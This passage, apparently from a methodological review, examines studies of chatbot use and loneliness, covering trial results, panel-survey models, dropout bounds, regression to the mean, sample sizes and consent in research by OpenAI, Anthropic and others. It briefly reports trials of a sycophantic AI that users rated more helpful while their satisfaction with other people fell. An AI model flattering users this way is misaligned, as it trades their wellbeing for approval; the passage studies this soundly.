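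| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral AI, 3 weeks | More helpful, more understanding | Satisfaction with other people lower by 0.20 standard deviations |
| Li | Chatbot or journal, 2 weeks | Less negative mood | No difference in loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games, 3 weeks | No direct comparison | No difference in loneliness or social health |
| Cachia and colleagues | Wellbeing app or waiting list, 6 weeks | No direct comparison | Loneliness fell slightly faster with the app |
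| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Not measured | Loneliness lower by 0.10 standard deviations, then by 0.16 |

All the later effects are small. If 50 in every 100 people in a comparison group are less lonely than the group's average, reducing loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations would raise that number to about 54. For the 0.20 gap in social satisfaction, the equivalent number would be about 58. Changes this small would be hard to notice in one person's life but could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

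The first three trials in the table show that a warmer or more supportive AI can make people feel better, or think better of it, without improving how they are doing weeks later. The MIT trial's revised results, which show no significant effect of a more engaging voice, are consistent with this. The group comparisons don't show whether the people who enjoyed the AI most did better or worse than others. Kirk and colleagues have enough data to check this, with more than 37,000 sets of ratings from people whose health they also measured.

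The trials' results differ more on loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely without AI, Cachia and colleagues found that they became less lonely with it, and two trials of companion-style chatbots found no effect. These results conflict less than they appear to. Li's trial and the Replika trial had only enough participants to reliably detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so either could have missed an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found. Adding ten minutes with a chatbot also changes most people's day less than giving up every AI assistant, which affects how they work, shop and look things up. An app that tells students to talk to someone may reduce loneliness for the same reason that taking ChatGPT away does.

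Kirk and colleagues' precise null result doesn't contradict the deactivation trial either. Their friendly and cold AIs took up the same amount of time, so if AI makes people lonelier by replacing human contact, it would have done so about equally in both groups.

Two studies disagree about whether a supportive AI loses its appeal over time. Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially with a friendlier AI, which they didn't find more helpful than a cold one. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more understood by a sycophantic AI over time and found it more helpful from the start. The studies used different models and asked different questions, but it may also matter that one AI acted like a friend and the other took the user's side. People may tire of an AI that claims to have feelings sooner than they tire of being told they are right.

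## Surveys that followed chatbot users over months

None of the wellbeing trials lasted more than six weeks, and in most of them people used a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. Most of what we know about people who choose to talk to chatbots for months comes from surveys. A single survey can show that lonelier people use chatbots more, but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. In a panel study, researchers survey the same people two or more times without assigning them to groups, so they can see whether a person's loneliness rose before or after their chatbot use did.

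Knowing whether chatbot use or loneliness came first rules out some explanations. If someone was already lonely in January and first tried a chatbot in March, the chatbot didn't cause the January loneliness. But a third factor could still have caused both. Losing a job in February, for example, could lead someone to start using a chatbot straight away and to feel lonely by the summer.

### The cross-lagged model

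Researchers often analyse panel data with a cross-lagged model. In the simplest version they measure loneliness and chatbot use twice, say in January and May, and estimate two equations:

$$\text{use}_{\text{May}} = a \cdot \text{use}_{\text{Jan}} + b \cdot \text{loneliness}_{\text{Jan}} + \text{error}$$

$$\text{loneliness}_{\text{May}} = c \cdot \text{loneliness}_{\text{Jan}} + d \cdot \text{use}_{\text{Jan}} + \text{error}$$

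The numbers $a$ and $c$ measure how much people stay the same. The number $d$ is positive if, among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used chatbots then were lonelier in May. The number $b$ is positive if, among people who used chatbots equally in January, those who were lonelier then used them more in May. Both can be positive at once. King's College London (2023) notes that researchers sometimes use the model to infer causes when other methods aren't feasible.

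The model can estimate effects that don't exist. Suppose shy people are always somewhat lonelier than others and always use chatbots more, but loneliness and chatbot use don't affect each other. One survey gives only a rough measure of a person's usual loneliness, because they may answer on an unusually good or bad day. Heavy chatbot use also suggests that they are shy, so it helps predict how lonely they will be in May. If half the variation in each measure is stable and half is temporary, and the stable halves have a correlation of 0.6, the model will estimate an effect of 0.16 standard deviations in both directions.

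Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, describes a long-running disagreement about the cross-lagged panel model. Newer versions compare each person with their own usual level, which removes stable differences such as shyness, but they need at least three waves. Defenders of the basic model reply that many psychological theories are about lasting differences between people. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested the basic model on randomly chosen pairs of correlated variables from a large long-running study, and nearly all the pairs appeared to show causal effects. It is unlikely that so many of them were really cause and effect, so a significant result from the basic model is weak evidence. The newer versions are better, but they wouldn't correct for the lost job, because it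 happened during the study.

### Four surveys in a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Each time, participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. In each survey, 26% to 30% reported some social use.

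The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more social use later? | Did social use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (a broader measure) | Yes | No significant effect |

Folk told 404 Media that changes in chatbot use have a "small effect" on later isolation, and that changes in isolation have an effect of about the same size on later chatbot use. He cautioned against calling this a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be changing both.

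In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the split by saying that social connection is part of a fairly stable self-image, which a few months of chatting wouldn't be expected to change. That is plausible, but a single question also tends to measure loneliness less accurately than a longer questionnaire. As in the shyness example, chatbot use then appears to predict loneliness that the question missed the first time. The one measure on which chatbots seemed to do harm is also the one most exposed to this error. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

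The researchers checked for some third causes. Participants reported major life events such as moving house, breaking up, starting a steady relationship or becoming a parent, and these didn't predict later increases in social chatbot use. But a list of such events would miss a slowly worsening depression.

The four-month gaps also limit what the surveys can detect. Someone who became isolated in the second week and turned to a chatbot in the tenth would report both in the same survey, which wouldn't show which came first. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six waves. When a person's internet use was more problematic than usual for them, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither predicted the other six or twelve months later. Effects that occur within weeks would produce that pattern, and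 so would a third factor that affects both.

### What chat logs add

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with bots that play characters, from fictional heroes to romantic partners. 237 of them also donated chat logs, which are useful because people's own accounts of why they use a chatbot can be misleading. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, surveyed users only once, so it can't show what came first.

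The researchers identified companionship in three ways and compared each with wellbeing, which they measured with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging.

| Evidence of companionship | How common it was | Link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| User chose it as their main purpose | 11.8% of users | −0.48 |
| User's own description of the relationship, such as "friend" | 51.0% of users | −0.32 |
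| Language model's classification of donated chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one such chat | −0.27 |

The third coefficient isn't directly comparable with the other two, because it concerns the share of a person's chats, not a yes or no. But all three are negative, and the third is the most useful. Unhappy people might be quicker to describe a chatbot as a friend, which would create a link in the survey answers even if they used it like everyone else. The third result makes that explanation less likely, because it relies on a language model's analysis of the conversations rather than on users' own descriptions.

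However, it is unclear from the logs what counts as companionship. Emotional and social support was the most common topic, appearing in 80.3% of donated sessions. In one example from the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on their legacy in an ongoing conflict. That sounds more like a fantasy story than a request for support. OpenAI's classifiers had instructions to disregard fiction, which is hard on a site built for role-play. Donors also chose which chats to share, and they had lower wellbeing than other users and were more willing to confide in chatbots.

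Zhang and colleagues also report that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. Both results were significant only when the researchers used the main-purpose question, where about 133 people gave companionship as their answer. Neither result was significant when they used the users' own descriptions. When they used the logs, the result for intensity wasn't significant and the model for confiding didn't work.

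The logs give reason to suspect that users' unhappiness often came before their chatbot use. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Others described childhood trauma. The chatbot may have affected these users, but it didn't cause their childhood experiences. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is therefore stronger than a one-time survey can support, even with the word "may".

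### From companionship to less human contact

Much of the same team then surveyed Character.AI users twice for *Living with AI Companions*. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second, an average of 362 days later. The researchers used a statistical correction for the people who didn't return. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots intensively at the start also tended to confide in them more a year later. Some of this growth may reflect who stayed, since people who never came to like their chatbot had less reason to keep using it.

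The researchers propose that companionship lowers wellbeing by taking time from other people. For intensity of use, the figures behind that path are:

- People who used chatbots one standard deviation more at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
- One standard deviation more time with others went with 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing.
- Multiplying the two gives an effect of about −0.02 through human contact.

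But all three measures come from the second survey. The researchers didn't ask about in-person contact in the first, so they can't tell whether it fell. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives the same answer whatever the order of events, and at least three orders would fit the data.

| What happened | How it might look in one person's life |
|---|---|
| Chatbot use reduced contact, which lowered wellbeing | A user spends evenings with a character and stops going to choir |
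| Loss of contact increased use and lowered wellbeing | The choir closes, and the user fills the evenings with a character |
| Low wellbeing reduced contact and increased use | A depressed user stops going out and chats in bed |

The model controls for wellbeing at the first survey when predicting wellbeing at the second, but not when predicting contact, so people who were unhappy all along could account for part of the −0.17. It also omits the path from early wellbeing to later chatbot use, although cross-lagged models are meant to test both directions and Folk and Dunn found an effect in this direction on both of their measures.

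A cleaner test compares people who started out with equal wellbeing. Those who used chatbots more at the start had slightly lower wellbeing a year later, by about 0.06 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. The researchers split this into a direct part (−0.03, not significant) and a part that ran through continued use (also −0.03). Use was measured before the later wellbeing, but the association is small and a third cause could easily produce it.

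To test how much timing mattered, the researchers simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys by blending the first and second measurements. The link with later wellbeing was negative for every blend, but weakened as the first measurement got more weight. This would happen if chatbots affected wellbeing quickly, or if people used chatbots more when they felt bad. Distinguishing between these explanations would require at least three survey waves, each measuring use, contact and wellbeing.

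### Comparing the surveys with the experiments

The best support for the proposed path comes from outside the surveys. The trial that paid people to give up AI for two weeks found that they saw other people more. Most of them used ChatGPT for work, though, so this is not direct evidence about AI companions.

The null results of Guingrich and Graziano and of Kirk and colleagues look less consistent with the surveys. However, the first trial was too small to detect such small effects, and the second compared a friendlier AI with a colder one, not with having no AI. A larger experiment agrees with the surveys. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week study from CESifo, an economic research network, of more than 12,000 French adults. The study found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier even though they feel better about the conversation.

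Surveys and trials could also produce different results and both be correct, if chatbots suit some people and displace company for others. Imagine that out of every 100 people, a chatbot makes 10 isolated people half a point less lonely, makes 10 sociable people half a point lonelier by keeping them at home, and has no effect on the other 80. A trial that gave all 100 the chatbot would correctly find an average effect of zero. Now suppose people choose whether to use it, and a year later the heavy users are eight of the sociable people and four of the isolated ones, because the other isolated people have found friends. Those 12 heavy users are on average 0.17 points lonelier than they would have been without the chatbot. A survey that compared them with truly similar non-users would correctly find harm.

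The evidence that isolated people benefit more is mixed. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. But among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese survey in which using AI companions was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among lonely people.

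Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on Character.AI and found no sign that using chatbots for companionship made up for having few friends. But more intensive use overall went with higher wellbeing, mainly among people with few friends. An extra unit of intensity went with 0.36 more wellbeing for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 more for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger. The researchers interpret the same results less favourably, emphasising that friends mattered less to the wellbeing of intensive users and suggesting that heavy use may weaken the benefit of friendship. These are all one-time surveys, so happier people may have been more enthusiastic users.

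What people use a chatbot for may matter as much as who they are. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and half used AI for something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Survey responses might look the same whether someone spent an evening using a chatbot to prepare for the conversation or to avoid the person. Severely lonely people might have the most to gain or lose, but the Association says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help them.

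## Dropout and the measurement of outcomes

Researchers can link someone's approval of a chatbot to a later outcome only if the person comes back and reports it. In several of the studies described so far, most participants or chats had no such follow-up report.

| Study | At the start | With a final measurement | Share | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT trial | 2,539 people | 981 | 39% | 28 days |
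| Character.AI survey | 1,182 people | 439 | 37% | About a year |
| Browser extension | 182 chats | 71 | 39% | About two days |
| Trial of giving up AI | 625 people | 442 | 71% | Five weeks |
| Replika trial | 183 people | 133 | 73% | Seven weeks |
| UK advice trial | 2,302 people | 2,190 | 95% | Two to three weeks |

How much the researchers asked of people probably helps explain these differences. Luettgau and colleagues wanted one conversation and one return visit, and raised the pay from about £12 an hour to £18 for the return. Fang and colleagues wanted 28 daily sessions, each with a survey, and paid $100 for completing the study. The length of the wait doesn't explain the differences, since the browser extension lost most of its chats within days.

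Some of the 1,558 people missing from the MIT trial didn't choose to leave. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days running, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, or took more than 72 hours to complete a weekly survey. The total therefore includes people who were too busy one week to meet these requirements, as well as people who lost interest in the chatbot.

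The Character.AI figure is less bad than it looks, because most of the loss came from people leaving Prolific, the recruitment site, which has nothing to do with chatbots. According to *Living with AI Companions*, nearly 60% of the original sample had stopped using Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Of the remaining people, about 478, 439 (92%) answered. However, those who left Prolific still differed from those who stayed.

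In the browser study, the missing data came from individual chats rather than from participants dropping out. The extension prompted users for a second rating only when a matching message arrived in Gmail, and users could dismiss the prompts. Advice about a quarrel with a partner had little chance of a second rating because quarrels, unlike hotel bookings, usually don't produce an email. Some participants also chatted on their phones, which the extension couldn't record.

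The pop-up survey in OpenAI's platform study drew 1,743 responses from heavy users. Phang and colleagues could match only about 400 of these people (23%) to usable conversations, because they analysed only people who chatted mostly in English.

### The worst case

Suppose that 20% of the 981 people who finished the MIT trial, about 196, had said the chatbot harmed them. The rate among all 2,539 participants could then be anywhere from 7.7%, if none of the 1,558 missing people were harmed, to 69.1%, if all of them were. The data can't narrow that range without further assumptions.

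In general, if a share $r$ of participants finish and a share $p$ of the finishers report harm, the rate among everyone lies between two bounds:

$$rp \;\le\; \text{rate among everyone} \;\le\; rp + (1-r)$$

The distance between the bounds is $1-r$, the share of people missing. It doesn't shrink as the study grows if the dropout rate stays the same. In the UK trial, where 95% came back, a 20% rate among finishers would mean a rate between 19% and 24% among everyone.

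In the browser study, users lowered their trust rating in 32 of the 71 chats they rated twice, or 45%. Among all 182 chats, the share could be anywhere from 18% to 79%, because users did not rate the other 111 twice.

A chatbot is very unlikely to have harmed everyone who left a trial, so a researcher might assume that the harm rate among the missing was between half and twice the rate among finishers. In the MIT example, the overall harm rate would then be between 14% and 32%. The assumption may be wrong, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

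### Weighting and the Heckman correction

Researchers usually want a single estimate, and they can get one by giving more weight to returning users from groups with high dropout. In a made-up study of 500 light users and 500 heavy users, 300 light users return and 10% of them report harm, while 100 heavy users return and 40% of them report harm. The raw rate is 70 out of 400, or 17.5%. With weighting, each returning heavy user counts five times, because only one in five came back, and each returning light user counts 1.67 times, which raises the estimate to 25%.

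This assumes that the heavy users who returned resemble those who didn't. If 60% of the missing heavy users had been harmed, the true rate would be 33%, and the data would not reveal it. The mixed-effects models that Zhao and colleagues used in the trial of giving up AI need a similar assumption. These models use the early answers of people who later left, but they assume that, given those answers, leaving was unrelated to what people would have said next.

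*Living with AI Companions* used the Heckman correction, which tries to correct for unmeasured reasons for leaving. It starts with a model of who returned. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return, with 37% lower odds for each standard deviation of use. People with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return, with 27% lower odds for each standard deviation.

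If $q$ is a person's score in that model, the correction adds this term to the model of wellbeing:

$$\lambda = \frac{\phi(q)}{\Phi(q)}$$

Here $\Phi(q)$ is the person's predicted chance of returning, and $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at $q$. $\lambda$ is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance. A person who returned despite a low predicted chance probably had some unmeasured reason to, such as a lot of free time. If free time also affects wellbeing, then wellbeing among the returners should vary with $\lambda$, and including $\lambda$ in the model removes that variation.

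To separate this from ordinary differences between people, the researchers need something that affects whether people return but does not itself affect the outcome. Their best candidate was the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific. An increase of one standard deviation in that number roughly doubled the odds of returning. However, someone who does thousands of small online jobs may be short of money or spend a lot of time at home, and both could affect wellbeing and contact with other people. The correction also assumes that unmeasured factors follow a bell curve. It is a reasonable attempt, but it replaces the assumption behind weighting with others that are just as hard to check.

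### When dropout biases a trial

Dropout doesn't always bias a randomised comparison. If people leave because they are moving house or starting a new job, and do so equally in every group, the comparison among those who remain is still fair. The trial is less precise, though, and its result describes people with settled lives, who may respond differently from everyone else.

Dropout causes bias when the assigned chatbot affects which people leave. Suppose 100 people get a friendly chatbot and 100 get a cold one. Half of each group is lonely, and neither chatbot changes that. Twenty people who aren't lonely find the friendly chatbot silly and leave. Twenty lonely people find the cold one upsetting and leave. Among those who remain, 50 of 80 in the friendly group are lonely (63%), compared with 30 of 80 in the cold group (38%). Friendliness wrongly appears to cause loneliness, even though both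 groups lost the same number of people.

Equal dropout rates are reassuring but don't rule out bias. Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between their nine groups, and with only 5% missing, there is little room for bias. In Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, about 12 of 90 people dropped out of the chatbot group and 16 of 93 dropped out of the word-game group.

The MIT trial is harder to judge. Fang and colleagues divided the 2,539 people evenly among nine groups of about 282. The smallest group finished with 99 people and the average was 109, so no group lost far more than the rest. But people assigned to voice had to hold at least ten spoken conversations to count as completing the trial. A shy person who felt awkward talking to a phone could fall short of that in a voice group but complete the trial in a text group.

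Dropout was clearly unequal in Zhao and colleagues' trial. They had the control group give up AI for one day, instead of not at all, partly to prevent this. Two weeks after the trial ended, 76% of the group assigned to give up AI for two weeks answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, which had earned far less for taking part.

One way to see how much this could matter is to remove people from the group with the higher response rate until the two rates match. That means removing about 14% of the two-week group's answers. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, removing the loneliest members would lower the group's average loneliness by about 0.26 standard deviations, and removing the least lonely would raise it by the same amount. The estimated effect at follow-up was −0.16, so the true effect could be anywhere from −0.42 to +0.09.

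These are extremes, and accounting for how lonely people were before the trial would narrow the range between them. They also depend on the assumption that nobody left because they had been assigned the longer break, though someone who needed ChatGPT for work might have.

### People who quit the chatbot

People can stop using a chatbot without wanting to leave the study, but researchers often lose them in both ways at once. The MIT trial's rules excluded participants who stopped chatting for a few days, even if they would have been willing to fill in the last questionnaire.

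The people who stop using a chatbot may be the most informative. For example, 1,000 people might start using a companion chatbot. It might give 100 of them the confidence to make friends, so that they no longer need it and stop using it. Another 100 might realise that it is keeping them at home and delete it, while the other 800 feel about the same as before and keep using it. A study of the remaining users would find no effect, because it would miss the 200 people the chatbot had affected.

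Quitting can also distort ratings. If half of a chatbot's users rate it 2 out of 5 and half rate it 4, the average is 3. When the unhappy half leaves, the average rises to 4 even though nobody has changed their rating. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week study of chatbots that coached people to exercise, reports that 18 participants didn't finish and suggests that the chatbot's repetitiveness may have been a reason. If so, the later ratings came from the people who minded repetition least.

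*Living with AI Companions* handled dropout better than most studies by keeping the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots in the analysis and counting their use as zero. Leaving them out gave similar results. But counting their use as zero treats someone who got bored the same as someone who quit because the chatbot was taking over their evenings. More intensive users were also less likely to quit, with nearly double the odds of continuing for each standard deviation increase in use.

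A trial can avoid much of the problem by paying people to complete the final survey whether or not they kept using the chatbot, and by asking those who stopped why they did.

### A baseline after the first week

Outcomes are hard to measure even for people who stay until the end. Measuring change requires a baseline from before people used the chatbot, but in the MIT trial, Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after a week.

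The study measured its baseline after the first week because the questions include how far people agree that they would be unable to bear losing access to the chatbot, which makes little sense to someone who hasn't used it. The drawback is that any effect the chatbot had in that week became part of the baseline. If one voice raised dependence from 1.2 to 1.5 within days and it then stayed at 1.5, the analysis would show no change.

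Adjusting for a score that the chatbot may already have affected can also hide a real difference between groups. Researchers could compare the final scores without that adjustment, since random assignment makes the groups similar. They could also have asked some participants about dependence before the study, because 47% already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week.

Scores on both scales were low after the first week, averaging 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible. Most people therefore had almost no room to improve.

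### Regression to the mean

People who score unusually low on a questionnaire tend to score higher the next time, even if nothing has happened to them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens because part of any score is temporary. The socialising scale, for example, asks how many friends and relatives a person has seen or heard from since last week. Someone who normally sees four friends a week but has just had flu will get a low score, and a month later will probably be back to four. A researcher who didn't know about the flu might credit the chatbot with the increase.

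Phang and colleagues report three correlations that would be puzzling without it:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Socialising at the start and time with the chatbot | −0.09 |
| Time with the chatbot and change in socialising | −0.217 |
| Socialising at the start and change in socialising | −0.069 |

From the first two, one would expect the least sociable people to have declined the most. The third shows that they tended to improve.

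Multiplying the first two gives about +0.02, roughly the correlation expected between starting level and later change if time with the chatbot were their only connection. This correlation is tiny, and regression to the mean pushes it in the opposite direction. The change is the final score minus the starting score, so a starting score that is low by chance makes the change look better. All four scales in the trial showed the same pattern.

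People recruited because they are lonely, or singled out afterwards as the loneliest participants, will probably improve somewhat even without an intervention. Random assignment accounts for this because equally lonely people in each group should improve by the same amount on their own. A before-and-after comparison of one group can't separate that improvement from the effect of the intervention.

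### What people report and what they do

Most of the outcomes in this research are people's own reports, which can differ from records of what they did. After the trial of giving up AI, for instance, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group, but the gap in ChatGPT records was only 0.11 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance.

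The reports may still be right, because the records covered only ChatGPT, sharing them was optional, and time spent varied so much between people that the comparison had little statistical power. But participants knew what the study was about, and those who had just been paid to give up AI for two weeks may have wanted to believe that the change had lasted.

Asking people directly whether something helped is particularly unreliable. At the follow-up in the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was the same size among people who had only discussed a hobby. The answers seem to reflect general satisfaction with having done something, so they wouldn't help anyone tell good advice from harmless advice.

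Researchers have to measure loneliness through self-reports rather than recorded behaviour, since people can be lonely in company. They can still ask questions that leave less room for interpretation, such as "How many friends have you heard from since last week?" That question has a right answer, which researchers could partly check against a phone's call log.

### When to follow up

A study's findings can depend on when the final measurement is taken. Zhao and colleagues saw no clear difference in people's sense of competence or autonomy when the two weeks without AI ended. Two weeks later, both were 0.18 standard deviations higher in the group that had given it up for longer. But measuring many things on several dates makes chance results more likely, so the finding needs repeating.

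An average over the whole period can also hide a trend. Averaged over the two weeks, the difference in time spent socialising wasn't statistically significant, but it grew by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 in total.

The right date to ask for a second rating depends on the kind of outcome. For travel advice, the email that led Gebreegziabher and colleagues to ask for one might be a booking confirmation, which arrives before the trip. The user would then know whether the hotel had a room, but not whether the hotel was any good.

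Other things can also change over a longer gap between measurements. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as possible reasons why loneliness and socialising both fell during their trial. The Character.AI survey avoided some of this with an average gap of almost exactly a year, but the gaps varied by about three months either way, so many people answered in different seasons. The researchers also had no record of how the service's chatbots changed in the meantime.

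### Long conversations and rare harms

Conversation classifiers that check each message separately are more likely to mislabel long conversations, which can make heavy users look more emotional than they are. Fang and colleagues reported the share of messages flagged, which doesn't rise with length in this way. But one desperate message in a chat of 300 would barely change that share. Researchers could measure the classifier's error rates for short and long conversations by having people check a sample of each.

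Averages can also hide changes that affect only a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues counted individuals who got worse as well. They used two short questionnaires, one on depression and one on anxiety, each with an established threshold at which a person may need clinical attention. About 6% to 8% of participants in each group crossed that threshold or worsened by at least two points between the first session and the follow-up.

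Among users who took a chatbot's advice, 7% got worse. The rate was similar among people who had only talked about a hobby, so most of these users would probably have got worse anyway. Without that comparison, the 7% would have looked alarming. A small amount of real harm is also hard to detect, because it would appear as a slight increase in something already fairly common.

### How many people a study needs

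Luettgau and colleagues chose a sample size similar to those in comparable studies, including the MIT trial, rather than calculating in advance how many people they needed. The MIT trial's precision is open to question because the March version of the paper seems to have counted each participant five times.

The main table in that version lists 981 observations, but its other figures fit 4,905 rows of data, or one row per person for each of the five surveys (one before the trial and one each week). With about 327 people in each mode, the standard error for the difference in loneliness between two modes should be about 0.031 points. The table gives 0.014, which would be right for a study five times as large.

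With the larger standard error, the finding that users of the neutral voice were less lonely than text users has a p-value of about .20, not the reported .005. Another model in the same paper, which did account for repeated answers from the same person, showed no significant effect of voice on any of the four scales. This may largely explain why the effects disappeared in the October revision. The link between time spent and loneliness remains after the correction.

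For a new trial comparing two chatbots, the usual formula for the number of people who must finish in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 0.1, about the size of the loneliness effect in the trial of giving up AI, $n$ is 1,568. If 60% of participants drop out, the researchers must recruit 3,920 people per group, or 7,840 in total.

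Good baseline measurements considerably reduce the number of recruits needed. In the MIT trial, participants' starting loneliness and a few other facts about them accounted for 75% of the variation in final loneliness. Adjusting for these would cut the number needed to about a quarter, or roughly 2,000 recruits.

Studies of rare harms need far more people. To detect a rise from 7% to 8% in the share of people whose mental health worsens, a study would need about 10,900 people to finish in each group. With 60% dropout, it would have to recruit more than 54,000 people in total.

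Recruiting more people makes up for lost precision but does not reduce bias. With 60% missing, the rate of harm among everyone who joined could still lie anywhere in a range 60 percentage points wide. If 95% returned, as in the UK trial, the range would be five points wide, and about 3,300 recruits would be enough to detect the 0.1 difference even without adjusting for a baseline.

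## Consent and privacy

Linking a rating to a later outcome always requires a way to recognise the same person or conversation at two different times, and much of privacy protection consists of removing the means to do this. In the UK advice trial, for example, researchers heard back from 95% of participants because they could contact each of them again.

In the example of the quarrel, if the company deletes user 4471's number and the conversation number, nobody can find out who had the quarrel, but it also becomes impossible to tell that the same person liked the draft and later regretted it. If the company keeps the numbers, an employee or a thief who gets the account list can read about user 4471's relationship.

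A common compromise is to give each person a code and store the list matching codes to people separately. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a four-week study of a chatbot for managing stress, did this. Its 60 participants rated their mood before and after each session and filled in stress questionnaires over the weeks. The study stored these answers under codes and kept email addresses separately, so early ratings could be compared with later stress without names in the data. But anyone with both files can link the answers to people, and a friend might recognise a participant from what they wrote.

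### What OpenAI and Anthropic could link

In their study of ordinary ChatGPT use, Phang and colleagues linked each person's records without keeping the text of the conversations. OpenAI stored each answer to the pop-up survey with the user's internal identifier. The classifiers saved only their labels, such as "yes" for the use of pet names. The researchers used the identifier to connect heavy users' survey answers to these labels, but not to look up anything else about them.

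Nobody can read the conversations, which protects users from curious staff but also makes it impossible to find out what happened in a surprising one. Only the survey was voluntary. The classifiers ran on heavy users' voice conversations under OpenAI's general policy on user data, so someone who closed the survey pop-up was still part of the study.

OpenAI and MIT obtained an ethics board's approval for the 28-day trial, and each paid participant explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data. This consent allowed Fang and colleagues to examine the conversations more closely, for instance by scoring how much people disclosed about themselves. Participants used separate ChatGPT accounts, which kept their earlier private conversations out of the study.

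Sharma and colleagues had far more conversations but were much less able to link them. They used the tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. Language models label conversations, sort them into groups and summarise each group, so that people don't need to read the originals. Even the remarks attributed to regretful users, such as "it wasn't me", are illustrations and may not be anyone's exact words. Privacy restrictions are also why the researchers looked at each conversation on its own.

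According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores rated conversations for up to five years. It removes deleted chats from its storage systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*, although chats that users allow it to train on can also stay for five years. Five years is long enough for most advice to succeed or fail. But Anthropic detaches the rating from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations, so a thumbs-up isn't linked to a later complaint in a new chat.

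### Asking before an experiment

Phang and colleagues think that users should know about any experiment relating to emotional wellbeing and opt in to it, particularly if the researchers are looking for psychological harm. This was one of their reasons for running a separate trial instead of testing different voices on ordinary users.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether their own posts would change. The experiment covered 689,003 people, and the effect was tiny. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, many people objected that nobody had asked the users for consent. The researchers had relied on the data policy that people accept when they open an account. The journal, *PNAS*, did not retract the paper but published an expression of concern about consent.

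Some defenders, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, replied that companies routinely change their products without asking users, and that measuring the effects of a change is better than not knowing them. With chatbots, too, it would be odd to let a company give every user a more flattering model without asking, but require permission to give it to half of them and check how they were doing. Such a rule would discourage companies from looking for harm.

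Some chatbot users are in serious distress, and deliberately giving them a version that might make things worse is hard to defend without their agreement. The case for special consent is weaker when a company only wants to ask users how things turned out after they used its ordinary product. They can ignore the question, and the company hasn't exposed them to anything new.

When users must opt in, the sample is self-selected. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) describes a relatively easy way to opt in, used with a mental-health chatbot called Ash. New users could agree during sign-up to let researchers use their data with identifying details removed. The app then offered a short questionnaire every two weeks about how users were functioning and how well they felt they worked with the chatbot. This provided an opinion of the chatbot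 and a later outcome from the same person. But the study included only people who completed the questionnaires at the start and in week four, so it would leave out someone who gave up on Ash in week two.

### Donated chat histories

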